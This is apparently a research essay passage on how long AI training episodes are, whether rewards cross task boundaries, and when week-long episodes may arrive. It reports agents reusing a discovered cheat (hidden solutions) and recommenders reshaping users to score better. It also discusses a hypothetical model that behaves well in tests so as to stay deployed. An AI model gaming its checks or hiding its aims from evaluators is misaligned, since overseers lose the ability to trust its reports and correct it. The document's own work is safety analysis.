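Carlsmith says the incentivized episode can be at most as long as the training run. If a model keeps learning from its work with customers, its training has no fixed end, so this limit keeps growing. How much this matters depends on the reward. A rating at the end of each conversation keeps the incentivized episode short if updates use only that rating. If the company instead rewards the model when a customer is still subscribed 30 days later, the incentivized episode for a five-minute conversation lasts a month.

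#### Choosing which model to keep

Developers train several versions of a model and release the one that does best. Krueger and colleagues simulated a related kind of selection with news recommenders, which predicted what users would click. A recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and drove away some types of user faster. This extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a weak model might show no sign of a problem that a stronger one would have.

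Carlsmith expects this kind of outer selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in most cases. Picking one of eight versions conveys at most three bits (log2 8), and a developer might do it only a few times, while gradient descent makes many updates to billions of weights.

Even weak selection can matter if it consistently favors the same trait. Redwood Research describes a model that wants to stay in use and will give up reward to do so. If developers keep discarding models that visibly chase reward, they may end up with a model like this, because it has a reason to behave well in tests. Its aim would extend beyond the training episode, no matter how short the episode was.

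### An experiment with persistent sessions

Meta's *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of training across tasks. It first tested how existing models behave when a session continues from one task to the next. Each session contained up to 20 tasks in GAIA2, a simulated smartphone with email, contacts and a calendar, and up to 40 in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues. The conversation and the agent's own files carried over between tasks. The researchers also ran every task in a fresh session for comparison.

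The leading models used 20 to 60% fewer output tokens in long sessions. They reused scripts and knowledge of the code from earlier tasks, but also repeated earlier mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and the limit carried over to later tasks. Runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when they used scripts with a fixed limit, compared with 86.7% when they used scripts that checked they had retrieved everything.

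Agents could also reuse cheats. In a pilot run with a faulty setup, they discovered that the software's hidden history contained the correct solutions, and by the third task their success rate was 100%. This never happened when each task started afresh, because the reset erased what the agent had found. If training credited early actions with later success, it would reward searching for such loopholes even when the search came too late to help with the first task.

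#### How the reward crosses task boundaries

The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters, Muse Glimmer-30B, on GAIA2-style tasks. Each training run began with about 100,000 tokens of history from earlier tasks, which an untrained copy of the model had produced. The model then did six more tasks in the same session. For every task but the last, the reward was

R_i = 0.85 × r_i + 0.15 × (average of r for the later tasks)

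where r_i mostly measures success on task i. The last task counted only its own result. Reward therefore does cross task boundaries. The incentivized episode is up to six tasks long, but doesn't include the earlier history, because the model received no updates for that part.

The incentive to help later tasks is weak. A model gains by giving up some reward on the current task only if doing so raises the later average by at least 5.7 times as much (0.85 ÷ 0.15). Since r lies between 0 and 1, the model cannot gain by giving up a reward of more than about 0.18 on the current task.

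The researchers also trained versions without the long history or without credit for later tasks. The table gives success rates on SWE-Bench Pro, although none of the versions trained on software tasks.

| Training | Long history | Credit for later tasks | Fresh sessions | Persistent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | | | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | no | no | 46.3% | 24.4% |
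| Single tasks | yes | no | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks | no | yes | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks | yes | no | not given | 39.1% |
| Six tasks | yes | yes | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary single-task training didn't help in persistent sessions. Most of the full method's improvement came from practising with a long history, since single-task training with that history came within 1.2 points of the full method on all three test sets. Removing only the credit for later tasks lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but the 95% intervals overlapped. Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence that the credit helps.

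For now, developers can prepare a model for persistent work without rewarding it for effects on later tasks. They would lose some efficiency, since the full method used 21 to 41% fewer output tokens than single-task training with the same history. Rewarding those effects might help more over 40 tasks than over six, because more tasks could use a helpful script.

If developers link tasks, long episodes will arrive sooner than the time-horizon trend implies. One reward covering six consecutive attempts of similar length would make an episode six times as long. The trend would take 2.6 doublings (log2 6) to produce that increase, or about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. But only 15% of the reward in this experiment applied across tasks, so the pressure towards longer-term behaviour would be much weaker than in a single attempt six times as long.

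### Whether the incentivized episode is well defined

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span beyond which training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about consequences. A commenter on Carlsmith's text argues that this concept is confused, because we can know that such pressure is absent only for consequences that come after all training has ended. The commenter says we may know which events caused an update, but not which aims the update favoured, and would therefore call the span the "incentivizing episode".

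Developers with excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings could reward signs that it cares about next year. Training would then be aimed at producing a beyond-episode goal, even if every reward arrived within an hour. Training could also reward such a goal by accident, in less obvious ways, whenever good performance within the episode goes along with caring about later results. The commenter compares this to a number and its square, since keeping either one small also keeps the other small.

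Carlsmith accepts part of this. He agrees that a long-term goal might earn more reward even in a short episode, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more computation for the task. He still calls this a beyond-episode goal because the later consequences themselves don't affect the updates. He admits that a precise definition is difficult.

The objection shows that we can't prove by definition that short episodes produce short-term aims. The span is still meaningful, because whether a crash a month later changed the weights is a factual question about causes. Forecasters can estimate when such effects will begin, but their estimates can't show what a model trained on shorter spans will care about.

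The experiments with giving and taking raise a different difficulty because one training process can have several spans. Gradient updates might depend on four hours of consequences, while the choice of which model to release depends on months of customer results. Redwood Research's definition, a set of actions that share a reward, fits the six linked tasks well but population-based training less well, because each day there has its own reward and selection still favours giving. A developer would learn more by listing each process's span and estimating how strongly that process shapes the model than by giving a single figure.

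### Checking for links between episodes

A developer can start by tracing what each reward depends on. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from another model. If the setup persists between episodes, the developer would add leftover files, stored memories, other agents' changes and anything that affects the grader. If an arrow runs from an earlier episode to any of these, that episode can influence the later reward.

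The developer then has to trace where the later reward goes. It might enter the update for the earlier action, an average that covers both episodes, or a comparison between versions of the model. If it enters none of these, the episodes are isolated for training purposes, even if they share files.

Tracing can miss subtle links. Someone who read the Q-learning code would see a discount factor of 0 and might wrongly conclude that the agent would always take. The developer should also run a small version of the giving test with the real training algorithm. In one episode, the model could give up a point to leave a file that is worth ten points in the next. A control run would offer the same choice but delete the file between episodes. If the model learns to leave the file only when the file persists, training is rewarding effects across the episode boundary.

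A few passing runs aren't enough to rule out the problem. If a third of runs fail, as with Q-learning from its special starting point, five runs would all pass about 13% of the time and ten runs about 2% of the time. The developer should also vary the starting conditions and repeat the test with stronger models, since the problem appeared in the recommenders only once they were fairly accurate.

If the test finds a link, one remedy is context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that another agent receives the benefit of each gift. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, no Q-learning run gave gifts most of the time once swapping was used, and swapping nearly eliminated giving under population-based training. However, with ten agents and one-day intervals, agents still gave gifts up to 20% of the time, and swapping didn't work for the news recommenders. It would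 also prevent a coding agent from building the familiarity with a project that makes persistent sessions useful.

Developers can also give the finished model the button test, in which pressing the button gains one point now but loses ten in the next episode. They would need to run the same test on a copy trained on isolated episodes, because pretraining text alone could teach a model to give up immediate rewards for larger later ones. If only the model trained on linked episodes refuses to press the button, the links are the likely cause.

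## A worked forecast, from time horizon to episode length

We can combine the steps so far to calculate when the best models could do work that takes an agent a week or month. The calculation covers single, unconnected attempts that developers reward at the end.

months from November 20, 2026 = D × log2(g × s × (L − w) ÷ H)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Current 50% time horizon on tests | 27 hours |
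| D | Doubling time | 3.6 or 7 months |
| s | Agent's speed relative to a skilled person | 5 |
| g | Gap between tests and useful work | 1 (no adjustment) or 9 |
| L | Length of the episode in clock hours | 168 (a week) or 730 (a month) |
| w | Part of the episode spent waiting | 0 |

The test horizon and the faster doubling time come from Kinniment and colleagues. The slower doubling time comes from METR's long-run average. The gap comes from OpenAI's results on its own research, and the speed comes from METR's rough comparison of agents with people.

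### The calculation step by step

For a week-long episode of useful work at the fast rate, the working is as follows.

1. In 168 hours, an agent that works five times as fast as a person does 5 × 168 = 840 hours of human work.
2. Horizons on useful work are nine times shorter than on tests, so the test horizon has to reach 9 × 840 = 7,560 hours.
3. That is 7,560 ÷ 27 = 280 times the current horizon.
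4. An increase of 280 times takes log2(280) = ln(280) ÷ ln(2) = 8.13 doublings.
5. At 3.6 months each, 8.13 doublings take 29.3 months, which leads to late April 2029.

Leaving out the second step gives the date for tasks like METR's. The horizon then has to grow 31-fold, which takes 4.96 doublings, or 17.9 months.

| Episode length | Human work | Tests, 3.6 months | Tests, 7 months | Useful work, 3.6 months | Useful work, 7 months |
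|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week (168 hours) | 840 hours | May 2028 | October 2029 | April 2029 | August 2031 |
| Month (730 hours) | 3,650 hours | January 2029 | January 2031 | December 2029 | November 2032 |

These dates are much later than those for a one-week or one-month time horizon. At the fast rate, models reach a one-week horizon on tests in January 2027, but week-long episodes arrive only in May 2028. A one-week horizon means a 40-hour working week, while a week-long episode runs for all 168 hours of a calendar week, which is 4.2 times as long. The agent also works five times as fast as a person, so the episode covers 21 times as much human work. That requires another 4.4 doublings, which take almost 16 months.

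### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the April 2029 date and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Change that brings the date forward | Change that delays it | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 89 days: November 2028 | 7 months: August 2031 | 33 months |
| Gap between tests and useful work | 9 | 1: May 2028 | 33: November 2029 | 18 months |
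| Success rate at which training starts | 50% | 12.5%: June 2028 | 80%: December 2029 | 17 months |
| Current test horizon | 27 hours | 62 hours: December 2028 | 12 hours: September 2029 | 9 months |
| Agent speed | 5 | 2: December 2028 | 10: August 2029 | 8 months |
| Waiting | none | half the week: January 2029 | | |

The forecast depends most on the doubling time, because the calculation multiplies it by the number of doublings. Each extra month of doubling time delays week-long episodes by about eight months and month-long episodes by about ten. Doubling the gap or the agent speed delays either date by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months.

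A steady change in the doubling time also has a large effect over this many doublings. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves from April 2029 to August 2028. If each takes 10% more, it moves to May 2030. The date is similar if the gap keeps widening. OpenAI's figures for March and October imply that horizons on its research double about every five months. At that rate, a three-hour horizon reaches 840 hours in April 2030.

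#### The gap depends on the kind of work

The ninefold gap is an average over many kinds of research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models). If both kinds of task take people about three hours, and success falls with task length as it did across OpenAI's October results, the 50% horizon would be about 21 hours for the checks and half an hour for the programming tasks. At the fast rate, week-long episodes would then arrive in mid-2028 for the checks and early 2030 for the programming tasks. The real task lengths may well differ, so these dates only illustrate how far individual kinds of research can be from the average.

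Outside AI research, the differences could be even larger. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons for some kinds of work are a thousand times shorter than on tests, week-long episodes for that work would arrive in May 2031 at the fast rate.

#### An error in the test horizon may not matter

The table changes the test horizon by a factor of 2.3 in each direction, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered. But the gap of nine is the 27-hour test horizon divided by OpenAI's three hours, so it changes with the test horizon. If METR's true figure were 12 hours, the gap would be four, the horizon on OpenAI's research would still be three hours, and the date would stay in April 2029.

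The forecast for useful work therefore starts from three hours and takes only its doubling time from METR, so an error in the test horizon changes only the unadjusted dates.

#### Training can start before models succeed half the time

A developer can train a model on tasks before it reaches a 50% success rate on them. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of eight, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 66% of the time, which is enough for it to learn from most tasks with methods like GRPO. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the horizon at a 12.5% success rate is seven times as long as at 50%, so training on tasks of a given length can start 2.8 doublings, or ten months, earlier. OpenAI's results fit a flatter curve, which would let it start about 15 months earlier.

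With such an early start, seven out of eight week-long attempts would fail, so a developer may prefer to wait until more of them succeed.

#### Changing several inputs together

Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. With an 89-day doubling time, no gap and an agent only twice as fast as a person, week-long episodes arrive in October 2027. With a seven-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap and an agent ten times as fast as a person, they arrive in April 2033. The inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme, but these dates are five and a half years apart, so any forecast of a particular month looks much too precise.

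### Comparing the result with current training

By the same formula, episodes should currently last 5.4 hours without the ninefold gap and 36 minutes with it.

The slowest of Alibaba's training attempts often take four hours or more, which is closer to 5.4 hours. This probably reflects the kind of task. Developers train models mostly on work that a program can grade, like METR's tests, and can lengthen the episodes before models do well on messier work. The unadjusted dates are therefore a better guide to when long episodes become possible in training, while the adjusted dates better indicate when they become possible for the work companies want done.

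Another way to make the forecast is to start from a known episode length and ignore human task time altogether:

months to target = D × log2(target length ÷ current length)

If the longest ordinary episodes now last four hours and lengthen as fast as horizons grow, they will reach a week in July 2028 at the fast rate and January 2030 at the slow rate. These dates are only two or three months later than the unadjusted dates. The agreement is partly luck, since it depends on taking four hours as typical, but this method does not require guessing the gap or the agent's speed.

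Episode lengths also vary around the average. One commentator on training systems writes that, of two tasks that look identical, one can take 10 to 100 times as long as the other. If a few episodes last ten times as long as the average, they reach a week 3.3 doublings before the average does, which is a year earlier at the fast rate.

### Dates that fall after AI research may have changed

Every date in the main forecast falls after March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. Barring a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach a more demanding milestone in 2027, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

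If they are right, a constant doubling time is a poor guide to 2028 and 2029, because it comes from a period when people still did or directed most of the research. Growth could become much faster, and week-long episodes could arrive well before May 2028. Naam, by contrast, argues that useful abilities are growing far more slowly than such forecasts assume. The two sides disagree about how much progress on tests helps with real research, and the 3.6-month and seven-month columns don't cover the full range of answers.

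The forecast also calls for caution because it extrapolates so far. An 840-hour task is 28 times as long as the longest task in METR's old suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that tenfold increases in human time are not all equally hard, so five more doublings could be easy or very difficult, though they don't challenge the exponential growth in past horizons.

### Results that take a year to appear

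The formula gives no date for an episode that consists mostly of waiting. Suppose a company has an agent choose research directions and rewards each choice by what it has led to a year later. The episode lasts a year plus the agent's working time. That is 365 days and 5.4 hours for a 27-hour task and about 395 days for a 3,650-hour task, so making the task 135 times as long lengthens the episode by only 8%.

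The date therefore depends on when a company starts collecting year-long results. If it starts in January 2027, the first rewards arrive in January 2028, whatever has happened to time horizons by then. A company with good records could start training sooner by rewarding choices its agents made a year earlier, but those choices are less reliable to train on because an older model made them.

Some developers already train on real use, with much shorter waits. According to ZenML's *Training Agentic Models with Reinforcement Learning for Production Deployment*, the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer 2 model on its users' activity and releases an update about every five hours. Each update can draw only on what users have done by then, so a reward can reflect whether a user kept an edit, but not whether the edited program still worked a month later, unless Cursor goes back to old sessions.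 Doing so would lengthen the incentivized episode from hours to a month, even if the model had not improved.

### Training that rewards only subtasks

The formula also doesn't apply if developers reward each part of a project separately and credit that reward only to work on that part. An agent might spend a week on an 840-hour project made of 100 parts, each with its own tests and reward. The average rewarded episode would last 1.7 hours. If the horizon doubled and the agent took on projects with 200 such parts, it would work for two weeks, but the average episode would still last 1.7 hours.

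How far this is possible depends on whether large projects divide as easily as Cotra suggests. If no part takes a person more than 80 hours, an agent working five times as fast needs at most 16 hours for each part. At the fast rate, useful-work horizons would reach 80 hours in April 2028. Rewarded episodes could then stop growing at 16 hours, even as projects kept getting longer.

Some work, such as Cotra's example of a mathematician spending a year on a hard conjecture, may not divide into shorter tasks at all. Developers who want models to do such work would still have a reason to use episodes of about two and a half weeks. For software, the forecast's dates are better read as the earliest time long episodes become useful than as the time developers will have to adopt them.

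### Observations that would change the dates

#### Disclosed episode lengths

The most useful new information would be how long training episodes last at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because each version of the forecast implies a different length for an episode at the 50% horizon.

| Date | Tests, 3.6 months | Tests, 7 months | Useful work, 3.6 months | Useful work, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
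| November 2026 | 5.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| End of 2027 | 2.9 days | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| End of 2028 | 30 days | 2.8 days | 3.3 days | 7 hours |
| End of 2029 | 300 days | 9 days | 33 days | 24 hours |

If a leading company disclosed that its typical episodes already last a day, 2.8 doublings would remain before they last a week, which would take ten months at the fast rate. If its episodes still lasted two hours at the end of 2027, that could mean that the slowest version of the forecast is about right, or that developers are rewarding shorter pieces of work. Outsiders would also need to know what each reward covers to tell which explanation is correct.

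#### Horizons on real work

OpenAI's next results could show whether the gap is widening. Starting from three hours in November 2026, the horizon on its research would reach 9.5 hours by late May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, 6.9 hours if it doubled every five months, and 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven. A change in which tasks staff delegate could account for differences this small, so the results would be more informative if OpenAI reported the same kinds of task each time.

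Similar data from Anthropic would also help. If its models had only a threefold gap, the forecast for week-long episodes of useful work would move from April 2029 to November 2028.

#### Training on final outcomes

A technical report describing a single reward for several days of work would be strong evidence that developers are moving in the direction the forecast assumes. A system that rewards code based on whether customers still use it weeks later would also be strong evidence, and long episodes could then arrive before any date in the forecast. Reports that models learned to do month-long projects by training on short tasks, or on a judge's approval of each step, would be evidence against the forecast. They would make week-long episodes less likely to arrive at all, but they wouldn't show that the dates are wrong for developers who do reward whole projects.

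#### A change in the doubling time

A new doubling time would move the dates most, but it would be slow to detect. By late May 2027, the test horizon would be 86 hours at the fast rate and 49 hours at the slow one. The upper end of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.3 times the lower end. The two rates would take almost 16 months to produce horizons that far apart, so one model's result next spring can't show which rate is right. Results from several models measured on the same tasks could show this sooner, because errors in the task times would affect them all similarly.

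The estimate of past growth could also rise if METR releases the data ErnestScribbler has requested on who did its harder tasks. A deliberate slowdown would reduce future growth. Nguyen and Fithian say the idea was front-page news in the United States in summer 2026.

Longer tasks will also make the doubling time harder to measure. People typically make about four attempts at each of METR's tasks. Four attempts at an 840-hour task would take 3,360 hours, or about 1.7 years of one person's working time, to produce one data point. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR already relies on an expert's estimate of the time needed for 29% of its tasks, and that share is likely to grow. Once week-long episodes are possible, companies' own training records may be better evidence than any test.
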